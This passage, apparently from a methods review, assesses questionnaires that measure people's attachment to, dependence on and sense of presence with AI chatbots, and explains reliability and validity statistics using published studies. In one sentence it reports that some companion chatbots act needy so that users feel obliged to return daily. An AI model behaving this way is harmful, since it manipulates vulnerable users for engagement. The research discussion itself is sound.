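Yang and Oshio expected anxious users to use AI more often, but the correlation was −0.03. In a group of this size, any positive relationship is likely to be small. Part of the reason may be that their usage question ranged only from once to seven times a week, so someone who opened the app forty times a day could score no higher than someone who opened it every evening. Craving affection from a chatbot may also have little to do with how often someone uses it, since a student may use one daily for homework.

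The average anxiety score was only 2.26 out of 7, so most participants disagreed with the items. Questionnaires about partners go to people who have partners, but Yang and Oshio's scale went to people who had used AI, many of whom may have had no bond with it. A user with a secure attachment to a chatbot and a user who feels nothing for it could both score low on anxiety and avoidance. A person who won't confide in a chatbot because of privacy worries could score as high on avoidance as one who finds its warmth unpleasant. The scale therefore makes most sense for people whose answers to separate questions about the attachment functions have already shown that they have a bond.

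Some users may understate their feelings. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9 percent of students showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs but only 11.8 percent said they used AI for companionship. The students may have been embarrassed or unaware. But the gap could also come from a broad definition of companionship-style behaviour, such as one that counted thanks and small talk.

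Yang and Oshio validated only the Chinese version of the scale and printed the English version for information. *Beyond Overlap* (He, Lee and Yao, 2026) combined the items into a single score, with an alpha of 0.82. This loses the distinction between craving a chatbot's affection and keeping the chatbot at a distance, which is the reason the scale has two dimensions.

### Two instruments called the AI Attachment Scale

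In *Attachment to artificial intelligence*, Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2025) developed the 15-item AI Attachment Scale through five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. The items form three groups, which measure emotional closeness, social substitution and normative regard. Kasturiratna and Hartanto report strong convergent and discriminant validity and high test-retest reliability.

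Cheng and Yu (2026) published a separate AI Attachment Scale in the journal *Ergonomics*. It also has 15 items in three groups, which are emotional support, separation distress and secure base. Cheng and Yu found this structure in the answers of 531 people and confirmed it with 375 others. When a paper mentions "the 15-item AI Attachment Scale" without saying who developed it, the name could refer to either scale. The confusion arises partly because each team believed it was filling a gap. Kasturiratna and Hartanto described theirs as the first validated measure of AI attachment, and Cheng and Yu wrote that no validated scale with several dimensions existed.

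Cheng and Yu's groups follow attachment theory more closely than Kasturiratna and Hartanto's do. Emotional support is close to the safe haven, and only proximity seeking lacks a group of its own. Kasturiratna and Hartanto's emotional closeness could describe a friend as well as an attachment figure. Social substitution suggests that AI takes the place of people, which may result from a bond but is not part of one. A user could be deeply attached to a chatbot and still see her sister as often as before. The name "normative regard" suggests a view about how one ought to treat an AI, which would be nearer to anthropomorphism than to attachment.

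On the other hand, Kasturiratna and Hartanto's scale has been tested more broadly, in two countries and with repeated measurement. They found that people with stronger attachment tended to be lonelier and more socially anxious, but also reported more positive feelings and greater satisfaction with life. So a high score on this scale doesn't by itself mean that anything is wrong. Because these are correlations, we can't tell from them whether the chatbot cheers lonely people up or whether the more cheerful among the lonely grow fond of it.

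Kasturiratna and Hartanto found that time spent with AI was strongly associated with attachment, especially among people who used it for social and emotional reasons. Yang and Oshio found no such association for anxiety, meaning a fear of receiving too little affection. These results are compatible because closeness and anxiety are different things, so researchers can't treat "attachment" scores from the two scales as interchangeable.

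Cheng and Yu found that anthropomorphism was the strongest predictor of attachment to AI. People with anxious attachment scored higher (standardised coefficient 0.44) and people with avoidant attachment scored lower (−0.53). The finding on anthropomorphism is hard to interpret, because human-like chatbots may attract more attachment, or people who are already attached may describe their chatbot in more human terms.

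### Circles instead of statements

The Inclusion of AI in Self scale, by He and colleagues, uses pictures instead of the language of feelings. It adapts a well-known measure of intimacy in which people look at pairs of circles, one for themselves and one for their partner, and choose the pair whose overlap best shows the relationship. The scale has four sets of pictures, which show how far the circles for the self and AI overlap, how close together they are, how central AI is, and how large it is. He and colleagues tested the pictures on 195 students and 513 employees in China, and then on 240 people who answered twice, 15 days apart. The four answers formed a single factor.

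One advantage of using pictures for chatbots is that people can choose a circle without deciding whether a machine can have feelings. But the circles measure whether AI has become part of the person, which He and colleagues distinguish from attachment to it as someone else. A programmer who thinks of an AI as an extension of his mind could choose large, overlapping circles and feel no affection for it. Ruth misses her chatbot as she would miss another person, but she might place it entirely outside herself. Answers may still reflect both constructs, because He and colleagues link closeness between the circles to emotional attachment and size to difficulty functioning without AI. The scale also covers AI in general, so it would need rewording to compare particular chatbots.

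### Scales of dependence

A scale of dependence needs items on both loss of control and distress or harm, but few questionnaires with "dependence" in their title include both.

The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items and measures a single dimension, covering excessive trust in a chatbot's answers, compulsive consultation and difficulty managing without it. It has no clinical cut-off. Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, translated it into Spanish and gave it to 200 students in Paraguay. The single dimension fitted, with loadings from 0.54 to 0.87 and an alpha of 0.833. McDonald's omega, a reliability estimate that allows some items to reflect the construct more strongly than others, was 0.903. Students who screened positive for anxiety scored slightly higher, but the difference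 disappeared once Barrios and colleagues adjusted for background and field of study. Scores were not significantly linked to depressive symptoms.

One might expect people with a harmful habit to be more anxious or depressed. The lack of such a link could be due to the crude two-question screen for depression, or it could mean that students who trust a chatbot's answers and consult it constantly are mostly just getting through their coursework. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* treats scores on the same eight items as a degree of reliance, not as evidence of addiction, which is close to the second explanation.

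The Conversational AI Dependence Scale comes closer to the strict definition. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, based it on theories of problematic internet use and interviews with Chinese college students. Its 20 items fall into four groups, a structure they confirmed in a new sample. Two of the groups, uncontrollability and negative impacts, match the two halves of the definition.

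| Scale | Items | What the items cover | How researchers read a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | Trust, compulsive consultation, difficulty without a chatbot | As dependence or as degree of reliance, depending on the study |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 | Uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification, negative impacts | As excessive dependence |
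| AIDep-22 | 22 | Emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, loss of control | As overreliance |
| Adapted smartphone addiction scale | 8 | Loss of control, withdrawal, reduced efficiency | As problematic use |
| Adapted Internet Addiction Test | 15 | Cognitive integration and habit, loss of autonomy | As functional reliance, not addiction |

The AIDep-22 scale in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* counts "I delegate almost all my academic tasks to AI" toward the same total as an item about repeatedly trying and failing to cut down. A lazy but contented student could agree with the first item without having any trouble controlling their use, and the total can hide that difference. The loss-of-control items have an alpha of 0.89 on their own, so a researcher interested in dependence could score them separately.

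*A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* took eight items from a smartphone addiction scale and replaced the phone with AI. Items such as "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence" still work fairly well after the change, but a worker with a deadline might agree with that one for ordinary reasons. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* started from the Internet Addiction Test and ended with items on AI as an "external brain", which it treats as reliance rather than illness. Items written to detect addiction thus ended up measuring a working habit. The alphas for the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale and the last three scales in the table lie between 0.83 and 0.93, so internal consistency does not help in choosing among them.

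Yan warns that the field may produce "a stack of scales without a stable object of measurement". She or he separates trust, an expectation that the AI is competent or safe, from reliance, the decision to hand it a task. Either can be sensible, and even reliance without checking is more a mistake of judgement than a loss of control. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, reviewed 119 articles, 36 of them on dependence, and caution that the measures may confuse emotional with functional dependence. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) identifies at least seven instruments for problematic use alone.

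*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) reports that ten of the studies it covers used questionnaires the researchers had written themselves, and only three of those ten checked them with a factor analysis. Eight studies never defined problematic AI use, including two that had written their own questionnaires to measure it.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

Whether these scales are accurately named depends partly on whether people form attachments to chatbots or become addicted to them. In *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies from 2010 to 2025. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they counted a bond as attachment only if there was evidence of all four attachment functions. For problematic use, they looked for lost control, neglect of other priorities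 or continued use despite harm. They concluded that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

The review's standard for attachment is sound, because without it "attachment" means little more than fondness. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90 percent were lonely and 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from the app. Support is part of what a safe haven provides, but a telephone helpline provides it too. Still, the conclusion covers only what those 12 studies demonstrated. The set was not exhaustive, and the reviewers had to rebuild it after losing the records of their original search. Many users could have attachments that nobody has yet tested properly.

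Others think attachment theory already fits. Julian De Freitas argues, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, that relationships with AI companions draw on the psychological systems people use both to receive care and to give it. If he is right, the existing scales leave out giving care, because no item in Yang and Oshio's scale concerns looking after the chatbot. Some users do feel responsible for their chatbot. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* notes that some companions act needy so that users feel obliged to return every day.

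The strongest evidence for attachment comes from people who have lost a companion. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian study that followed 25 Replika users and found that updates and faults could make the chatbot seem like a different character and trigger grief. A Spanish study in the same review found pain and helplessness in a Replika community after users' companions were wiped, including talk of "losing a lifeline". This looks like separation distress, the fourth function of attachment. The findings come from people who cared enough to post or be interviewed, so they show that such distress occurs but not how often.

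But researchers also cite the same reactions as evidence of addiction. When Replika removed its erotic role play, users reported grief, anger and distress, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal. Attachment and addiction predict different responses to a replacement. An attachment figure is a particular individual, and a child who misses her father isn't consoled by an equally kind man. Someone in withdrawal wants the effect, so another product that supplies it should bring relief. Researchers could ask users who lost a companion whether a replacement with the same abilities relieved their distress. Nearly all the scales miss this difference because their questions are about "AI" rather than a particular chatbot.

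The case for addiction has some direct support. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish escapist role play, pseudosocial companions and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people can't stop asking questions. According to Neuroscience News, they compared 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted or feared they were with six components of behavioural addiction, such as conflict and relapse. Some posters couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, and said it had harmed their work, studies or relationships. The study can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because it selected posts about addiction, and no clinician examined the posters. Still, the posts suggest that some people meet both halves of the definition of dependence by their own account. Two of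 the three types need no bond with the chatbot, which is a good reason to measure dependence separately from attachment.

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intensive chatbot use as a behavioural addiction that can interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. The paper is a psychiatric viewpoint that draws on early clinical observations of vulnerable people, so it gives more reason to study the idea than evidence for it.

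*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. If "withdrawal" there means missing the companion, the correlation is partly built into the measures, because people miss what they love. Withdrawal is a poor item for distinguishing dependence from attachment, and failed attempts to cut down would be a better one.

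*What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a separate construct for bonds with responsive machines, distinct from both addiction and one-sided ties to celebrities. One of its four dimensions is perceived agency, but including that in the definition would be a mistake for measurement. A scale that required belief in the chatbot's agency could classify some of Manoli and colleagues' Replika users as unattached, even though they loved a chatbot they didn't think was sentient. It would also prevent researchers from testing whether that belief strengthens the bond.

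Some companion users turn to chatbots for comfort and grieve when they lose them, which covers two of the four functions of attachment, but there is little evidence that chatbots serve as a secure base. Researchers can measure each function without first deciding whether the whole counts as "attachment".

### What presence items leave out

A presence questionnaire would not measure any of this. The table pairs presence items with the attachment or dependence items that seem closest. Some items are abridged here.

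| Presence | Attachment or dependence | What the presence item leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| I felt like someone was really listening to me | AI is among those I want to be with when upset | Whether the user seeks it out for comfort |
| It felt as if someone had noticed me | I need the AI's affection to feel accepted | Whether the user needs what it gives |
| I felt that someone was there | AI is among those I don't like to be away from | How the user feels when it is gone |
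| I was sometimes influenced by my partner's moods | I wish the AI felt as strongly for me as I do for it | Whether the user wants the feeling returned |
| I remained focused on my partner throughout our interaction | I have tried to use AI less and failed | Whether the user can stop |

The presence items all describe what happens during a conversation. The attachment and dependence items mostly concern the rest of the day, such as when a user is upset at work, the app is down, or she has promised herself an early night. Adding more presence items wouldn't cover these situations, however well the items performed.

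Someone may also want to be with AI when upset in the way that other people want music or a diary, without any sense that somebody is there. Scores for attachment and for presence could even move in opposite directions. After a year, Ruth's feeling that someone is listening may fade as the novelty wears off and she learns the chatbot's habits of speech, yet she may miss it more than she did at first.

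## Checking that the scores are reliable

Ruth's presence score might fall while her attachment score rises, but a researcher can only distinguish this from chance if both scales are reliable. Test theory treats each score as the sum of random error and a true score, which is the average a person would get over endless repetitions. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. At a reliability of 0.80, error accounts for 20 percent of the variance in observed scores between users. Researchers can't observe true scores, so they estimate reliability from users' answers.

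### Alpha and omega

Cronbach's alpha needs only one sitting. For a scale with k items:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items had nothing in common, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. The more the answers rise and fall together, the more the total varies. When the items vary about equally, alpha depends only on their number and their average correlation, r:

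α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

McNeish (2017), in *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We'll Take It From Here*, lists four assumptions behind alpha: the items reflect a single construct, they all reflect it equally strongly, their errors are unrelated, and the answers are continuous and normally distributed. Answers from 1 to 7 are only approximately continuous and normal. Two items with nearly the same wording have related errors, because someone who misreads one will probably misread the other. Items rarely reflect a construct equally strongly, and when they don't, alpha usually comes out too low. McNeish cites a simulation in which alpha was up to 20 percent too low, so a scale with a true reliability of 0.70 would appear to be in the mid-0.50s. Even so, 109 of the 118 articles that McNeish checked in three leading psychology journals reported only alpha.

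Many methodologists prefer McDonald's omega because it drops the second assumption. It uses the loadings from a factor analysis:

ω = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of the items' error variances)

If three standardised items have loadings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the loadings add up to 2.0, which squared is 4.0. The error variances add up to 1.54, so omega is 4.0 / (4.0 + 1.54), or 0.72. Alpha for the same items is 0.69.

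That gap is small for such unequal items. *Thinking thrice about sum scores* notes that the gap is often small, but it can be larger. In simulations with four items and 100 people, Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, got an average alpha of 0.78 when the true reliability was 0.90. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, defend alpha, arguing that no model fits real data exactly and that an estimate that errs low is still useful. They also object that coefficients like omega measure how much of the variance a factor model explains, which isn't quite the same as how repeatable the scores are.

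Stefana and colleagues recommend reporting both alpha and omega, which is sensible because the difference between them is informative. Barrios and colleagues report an alpha of 0.833 and an omega of 0.903 for the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, which suggests that some of its items are much weaker than others. If alpha is higher than omega, the items probably share something that a single factor doesn't explain.

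### A high alpha from three different questions

Neither formula for alpha shows which items correlate with which. Suppose a scale has four presence items that correlate with each other at 0.7, four attachment items that do the same, and no correlation between the two sets. Alpha for the eight items is 0.77, which most journals would accept, although the total score mixes two unrelated things. Huysamen makes the same point with other numbers and advises checking how many dimensions the items have before calculating alpha.

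A high alpha can be mistaken for evidence that a set of items measures one thing. In *Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System*, Yang, Tian and Zhang (2025) asked 12 participants to play a worker with a problem, such as pressure to return to work too soon after a fall. Each participant sought advice from an ordinary chatbot and from a group chat with three artificial advisers, then rated each system on whether it felt human-like, whether its answers were practical, and whether they would adopt it. Alpha for these three items was 0.911 for the group chat and 0.817 for the ordinary chatbot. Yang, Tian and Zhang concluded that the items measure "a coherent underlying construct", which they called perceived social presence and trust.

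Yang, Tian and Zhang's three items have an alpha of 0.911, which implies an average correlation of about 0.77. Stefana and colleagues suggest a range of 0.15 to 0.50 and warn that higher correlations may mean the items repeat each other. These items cover different qualities, since a calculator can give practical answers without seeming human. The correlation is more likely high because participants who liked a system rated everything about it highly. With only 12 people, the true alpha could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.97, but a larger sample would not remove this effect. Factor analysis of these items wouldn't help either, because a one-factor model fits almost any three positively correlated items perfectly. The study would have needed several items on each quality. Its separate rating of human-likeness, which rose from 1.42 to 3.33, is a better measure of presence than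 the combined score.

### How many items a scale needs

The three social presence items in the Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire had an alpha of 0.67. Solving the second formula for r gives 0.67 / (3 − 2 × 0.67), an average correlation of about 0.40. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts what happens when a researcher makes a scale m times as long:

new reliability = m × old reliability / (1 + (m − 1) × old reliability)

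Doubling the scale to six items raises its predicted reliability from 0.67 to 2 × 0.67 / 1.67, or 0.80. Reaching 0.90 would take about 14 items. For a single item, the formula predicts a reliability of only 0.40.

These predictions hold only if the new items are as good as the old ones. It is hard to write 14 different statements about whether someone seemed to be there, and a researcher who runs out of ideas will start paraphrasing. Paraphrases raise alpha, but they mostly measure how people react to one phrase.

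### How far one person's score must move

The standard error of measurement expresses unreliability in points on the scale:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Attachment anxiety scores in Yang and Oshio's study had a standard deviation of 1.26 and a retest correlation of 0.69. The standard error is therefore 1.26 × √0.31, or about 0.70 on the seven-point scale. About two-thirds of the time, a user's score will be within 0.70 of their true score.

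A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single score. Psychologists divide the change by this standard error to get the reliable change index. They usually treat a change as real if the index is at least 1.96 in either direction, which chance alone would produce only 5 percent of the time. Here, the score must change by 1.96 × √2 × 0.70, or about 1.9 points. Because the score is the average of four whole-number answers, it moves in quarter points, so the change must be at least 2 points.

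The average score was 2.26 and the lowest possible score is 1, so a user who starts at the average can fall by at most 1.26 points. That is too small a fall to show up as an improvement, however much less she craves the chatbot's affection. The threshold for detecting a change is also uncertain, because only 108 people answered twice. Their data are compatible with a retest correlation from about 0.58 to 0.78, which would put the threshold between 2.3 and 1.6 points.

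Peipert, Cella and Hays (2024), in *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound*, allow weaker evidence in some uses, with a cut-off of about 1 instead of 1.96, which would lower the threshold here to 1 point. But they advise against using a measure with a reliability near 0.70 to judge individuals unless the researcher can tolerate a fair number of false alarms. They cite a simulation by Terluin in which the reliability was 0.70 and one person in ten had truly changed. In that simulation, 77 percent of the changes that met the stricter cut-off were real, compared with 48 percent of those that met the looser one. Anyone monitoring users for a rare problem should expect the same difficulty.

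### Comparing groups and judging one person

*We need to talk about reliability* (Matheson, 2019) gives the change needed in a group's mean as the individual threshold divided by the square root of the number of people. For 100 users who complete the attachment scale, that is about 0.19 points, compared with 1.9 for one user. This accounts only for measurement error, and a real study must also allow for users changing by different amounts.

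Matheson reports a convention in which a reliability of 0.70 is the minimum for research and 0.80 is adequate, while important decisions about individuals require at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. Researchers studying groups can compensate for a less reliable scale by recruiting more people. With a reliability of 0.40, they need about twice as many participants as with 0.80 to detect the same difference.

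Baker shows the effect of low reliability on judgements about individuals in another way, by calculating the chance that someone whose true score is in the top 5 percent will also get an observed score in the top 5 percent. The last column of the table gives this chance, calculated with her formula. The other columns assume that items correlate at 0.40 and that the standard deviation stays at 1.26, although in practice it would shrink a little as the scale got longer.

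| Reliability | Items needed | Change needed in one person's score (95% level) | Share of the true top 5 percent that the scale finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 2.7 points | 34% |
| 0.67 | 3 | 2.0 points | 52% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 1.6 points | 63% |
| 0.90 | 14 | 1.1 points | 74% |
| 0.95 | 29 | 0.8 points | 82% |

Baker wants a scale to find at least 80 percent of the people it is meant to identify, and she sets the minimum reliability at 0.90. For the top 5 percent, however, her formula gives a minimum closer to 0.94. A company that used a three-item scale to find its most attached users would miss about half of them.

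Reliability also depends on how much the respondents differ from one another. In Matheson's example, a bathroom scale can distinguish a brick from a feather but not one brick from another. Suppose an attachment scale has a reliability of 0.90 in a mixed group with a standard deviation of 1.5. Among devoted companion users, whose scores vary less, the standard deviation might be 0.8, and the same amount of error would give a reliability of only 0.65. A developer should therefore estimate reliability among the people it plans to study rather than copy the figure from the paper that introduced the scale.

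### Measuring a feeling that changes

The retest method assumes that the two measurements are equal apart from random error, as *Reliability of a probabilistic knowledge structure* explains. That is roughly true of a lasting trait over a few weeks, but not of a state such as presence. If Ruth's answers on Monday and Thursday differ, the retest correlation can't show whether the scale was inaccurate or the conversations were different. Asking her again ten minutes later about the same conversation would avoid this, but she might remember her first answers.

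Comparing alpha with the retest correlation helps a little to separate error from real change, because alpha reflects the error within one sitting, while the retest correlation reflects both error and change. In Yang and Oshio's study both were 0.69 for anxiety, so the differences between the two occasions were no larger than error alone would produce. For avoidance, alpha was 0.79 and the retest correlation 0.69, so some real change may have occurred over the month. The samples are too small to be sure of either conclusion.

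Repeated short measurements make it easier to tell real change from error. Suppose Ruth rates three presence items after every conversation for two weeks. If all three ratings fall on Thursday, she probably felt the chatbot was less present that day. If only one falls, she may have read that item differently or tapped the wrong number. Statistical models use how the items change together to separate lasting differences between people, real changes within a person, and error. The model in *Measuring motivational relationship processes in experience sampling*, a study of couples, estimates reliability separately for couples, persons, days and moments.

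A scale can measure differences between people more reliably than differences between one person's moments. *Changes in adolescents’ daily-life solitary experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic* used four items on good mood and seven on bad mood. Omega was between 0.91 and 0.97 for differences between people, but only between 0.70 and 0.82 for differences between one person's moments. Each person's average is more reliable because it combines many answers. If the correlation between single answers on different evenings is 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a ten-evening average a reliability of 0.91.

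Changes in scores are harder to measure reliably than the scores themselves, because subtracting one score from another removes the stable differences between people but keeps the error from both. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* reports that in trials of digital mental health programmes, people's average rumination scores were reliable, but the changes in those scores were less so.

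Asking a single item each evening takes users less effort, but one item can't separate real changes in what they feel from measurement error. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*, lasting differences between people accounted for 48 to 57 percent of the variation in single items on feeling insecure, lonely or sad. The rest was a mixture of real change and error. Asking two or three items each time is enough to make it possible to tell them apart.

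### Careless answers and other threats

Careless answers can raise alpha on a scale where most people score low, even though they are mostly noise, which should lower it. Suppose four items have nothing in common, and 90 percent of users pick 1 or 2 at random while the other 10 percent pick anything from 1 to 7 without reading. The careless users average 4 on every item and the rest average 1.5, so anyone with a high score on one item tends to have high scores on the others. Alpha is then about 0.78. Ten percent is realistic, since Yang and Oshio included instructions such as "Please choose 3" to catch people who weren't reading and ended up with 242 valid answers out of 265. Very fast completion and the same number all the way down the page are also signs of carelessness. A researcher should calculate alpha with and without these respondents. If it drops a lot without them, they were producing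 much of the agreement between items.

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire states. If agreeing always raises the score, as it does for all four of Yang and Oshio's anxiety items, the bias raises both the score and alpha, and researchers can't detect it from the data. They can detect it if the scale includes reversed items, because some people will agree with both a statement and its opposite. The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire has reversed items, whose scores researchers multiply by −1 before averaging. But hurried readers miss the word "not" in reversed items, and when that happens often, they form a separate factor that reflects only their wording.

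The Spearman-Brown formula predicts higher reliability as items are added, but it assumes that people answer the thirtieth item as carefully as the third. Long questionnaires tire people, which shows up as more missing answers and longer runs of identical answers towards the end. During development, researchers can shuffle the item order and check whether an item's loading drops when it comes late. For the final version, Stefana and colleagues advise putting the item with the highest loading first.

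Researchers can't calculate alpha for a short form with one item per construct, so data from a single sitting don't show how much error there is and look more reliable than they are. Stefana and colleagues recommend at least three items per subscale, and accept two only if they correlate above 0.70.

Floor effects occur when most people score near the bottom of a scale. They are likely with attachment and dependence items, because most people who use a chatbot have no strong bond with it. The signs are many answers of 1 and very little variance. In the construction study, the ordinary chatbot's human-likeness had a mean of 1.42 and a standard deviation of 0.49, which imply that all 12 participants rated it 1 or 2, so an even less human-like chatbot could hardly have scored lower. Adding statements that a mildly attached user would agree with, such as "I look forward to talking to the chatbot",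 would spread out the scores at the bottom. A statement as strong as "I need shows of affection from AI" can't separate these people, because nearly all of them will reject it.

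## Checking that the scores mean what they are taken to mean

Even a reliable scale can measure the wrong thing, and researchers can check for this in five steps. They interview users about how they understand each item, test whether the items group as intended among chatbot users, and test whether the scale measures something different from scales of related constructs. Next, they test whether it works the same way across languages, media and model versions, and compare the scores with what people do and what happens to them later. Interviews come first because they are cheap, and because an item that people misunderstand will distort every later test.

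### What "I felt that someone was there" can mean

Suppose three chatbot users each answer 6 out of 7 to "I felt that someone was there." The first feels this while typing but knows that nobody is writing back, so her answer reflects social presence. The second believes that a conscious being reads his messages, so his answer reflects a belief about minds. The third, who uses the chatbot for spreadsheets, is praising its writing, and means that its explanations are so clear that a person might have written them. Such differences in meaning hardly arise when the partner is human.

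All three answers look the same in the data. Researchers can tell them apart with *cognitive interviews*, in which people answer an item and then explain what they thought it meant and why they chose that number. The interviewer might ask "Who was the someone?" or "Would you have answered differently if the messages had been clumsy?" The item fails if people choose the same number for different reasons, or have to guess whether it is about the chatbot, the company or AI in general. A dozen interviews should reveal the common misreadings, but not how often each one occurs.

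*A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students' Intention to Use* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) skipped this step in its survey of 375 Chinese students about AI services for mental health. One anthropomorphism item stated that the AI's responses are natural and don't feel artificial, and a student could agree while thinking only of the prose. The questionnaire also named no particular service and switched between terms such as "generative artificial intelligence" and "AI psychological counseling tools", so one student may have had ChatGPT in mind and another a dedicated counselling app. Three experts reviewed the questionnaire and 66 students piloted it. The anthropomorphism items had an alpha of 0.817, which does not reveal either problem. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that several of their items may not fit the constructs well.

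More specific wording can separate the three readings.

| Reading | Wording that isolates it | Who might reject it after choosing 6 on the original item |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | While I was chatting, it felt as if someone was there | The spreadsheet user |
| Belief | Someone is really there and is aware of me | Ruth |
| Praise | The messages read as if a person had written them | Someone who felt accompanied by a clumsy chatbot |

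The man who believes in a conscious reader would probably agree with both statements, so researchers need to look at the pattern of answers instead of a single answer. Nobody has tested these wordings, and researchers also need to conduct interviews.

There is some evidence that people can give different answers about how an AI seems and what it is. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked participants how conscious AI assistants *seem* in conversation and whether they *actually are* conscious. Some participants had spent a month with a chatbot that sought a relationship with them, and others with one that avoided it. On scales from 0 to 100, the first group's ratings were 11.0 points higher for seeming conscious, but only 4.9 points higher on a combined score for being conscious, having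 emotions and being self-aware. Ratings of seeming conscious correlated at only about 0.3 with the other items. The questions concerned AI assistants in general, so they don't show what anyone believed about their own chatbot. Asking both questions together may also lead people to exaggerate the difference, which a researcher could check by asking some participants only one of them.

Researchers can also have people rate something that nobody would call a companion. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle, and gave both groups the same 22 items on anthropomorphism. Some players anthropomorphised the games. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that these players may have treated a game as an opponent, but the wording of the items could also explain the result.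 Some items are about whether the thing can remember and whether it is "responsive" or "lively", all of which can be true of a puzzle app. A good scale should give a crossword a score near the bottom, and researchers can check the answers to individual items to see which ones raise its score.

### Testing the structure on chatbot users

Researchers next give the surviving items to several hundred people who have just used a chatbot, and run a factor analysis on the answers. The survey should also include items on other things respondents might have in mind, such as the quality of the writing, because the analysis can't separate presence from good writing unless the survey asks about both. If "I felt that someone was there" loads on the same factor as "The messages read as if a person had written them", many respondents are probably using it to praise the writing. An item that loads on two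 factors is ambiguous. If all the items load on one factor, that suggests people are reporting how much they liked the chatbot.

A clean statistical result doesn't prove that people understood the items. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), 193 Korean students held a short scripted session with "Cure", an AI counsellor shown as a still picture. The anthropomorphism scale included Godspeed's pair "moving rigidly/moving elegantly", although Cure didn't move. Alpha was 0.90 with the pair and 0.89 without it, so answers to an item that made no sense for Cure agreed with the rest about as well as answers to the other items did. The students probably gave their general impression of Cure on every item. A factor analysis would have grouped the movement pair with the other four, much as Slater found orderly answers to questions about the colourfulness of a day.

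### The same item under different names

Discriminant validity is hard to establish if two research teams use nearly the same item for different constructs. In *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use*, Lan, Liu and Chen (2026) describe their anthropomorphism scale as also measuring social presence. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of the role-play platform Character.AI. Their "interaction intensity" scale included an item about being sorry if the chatbots were no longer available, which is closer to attachment than to amount of use.

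| What the item asks | One name | Another name |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it felt like dealing with a real person | Jang and colleagues: social presence | Fan and colleagues: anthropomorphism |
| Whether the AI has emotions | Jang and colleagues: social presence | Guingrich and Graziano: anthropomorphism |
| Whether it is machine-like or human-like | Jang and colleagues: anthropomorphism | Kirk and colleagues: relationship-seeking |
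| Whether it is warm | Lan and colleagues: perceived warmth | Kirk and colleagues: relationship-seeking |
| Whether it understands the user | Fan and colleagues: empathy | Kirk and colleagues: perceived understanding, a marker of attachment |
| Whether the user is sad to lose it | Kirk and colleagues: separation distress | Zhang and colleagues: interaction intensity |

Short, Williams and Christie used the cold/warm pair in 1976 to measure social presence, so the same item appears under a third name. Readers who compare findings on "anthropomorphism" and "social presence" across these studies may therefore be comparing answers to the same question.

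Many researchers test discriminant validity with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which is the average correlation between the items of two scales divided by the typical correlation among items within each scale. It is roughly the correlation the two scales would have if neither contained random error. In Fan and colleagues' survey, empathy and trust scores correlated at 0.71, and their alphas were 0.83 and 0.88. Dividing 0.71 by √(0.83 × 0.88) gives 0.83, which matches the ratio they reported. A ratio of 1 would mean that the scales can't be told apart. Fan and colleagues treat anything below 0.85 as adequate, and mention a looser limit of 0.90 for constructs that are similar in meaning.

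Lan and colleagues, who surveyed 538 Chinese students about using AI for learning, applied the looser limit. Their ratio was 0.893 for attachment and trust, and 0.864 for attachment and anthropomorphism. They concluded that the constructs were clearly distinct, but both ratios exceed the stricter limit. Sampling error alone could move the higher ratio by roughly 0.04 in either direction, and a ratio of 0.893 means that attachment and trust share about 80 percent of their variance. This matters for their main claim, that attachment to an AI leads students to trust it, which can only hold if attachment and trust are different things.

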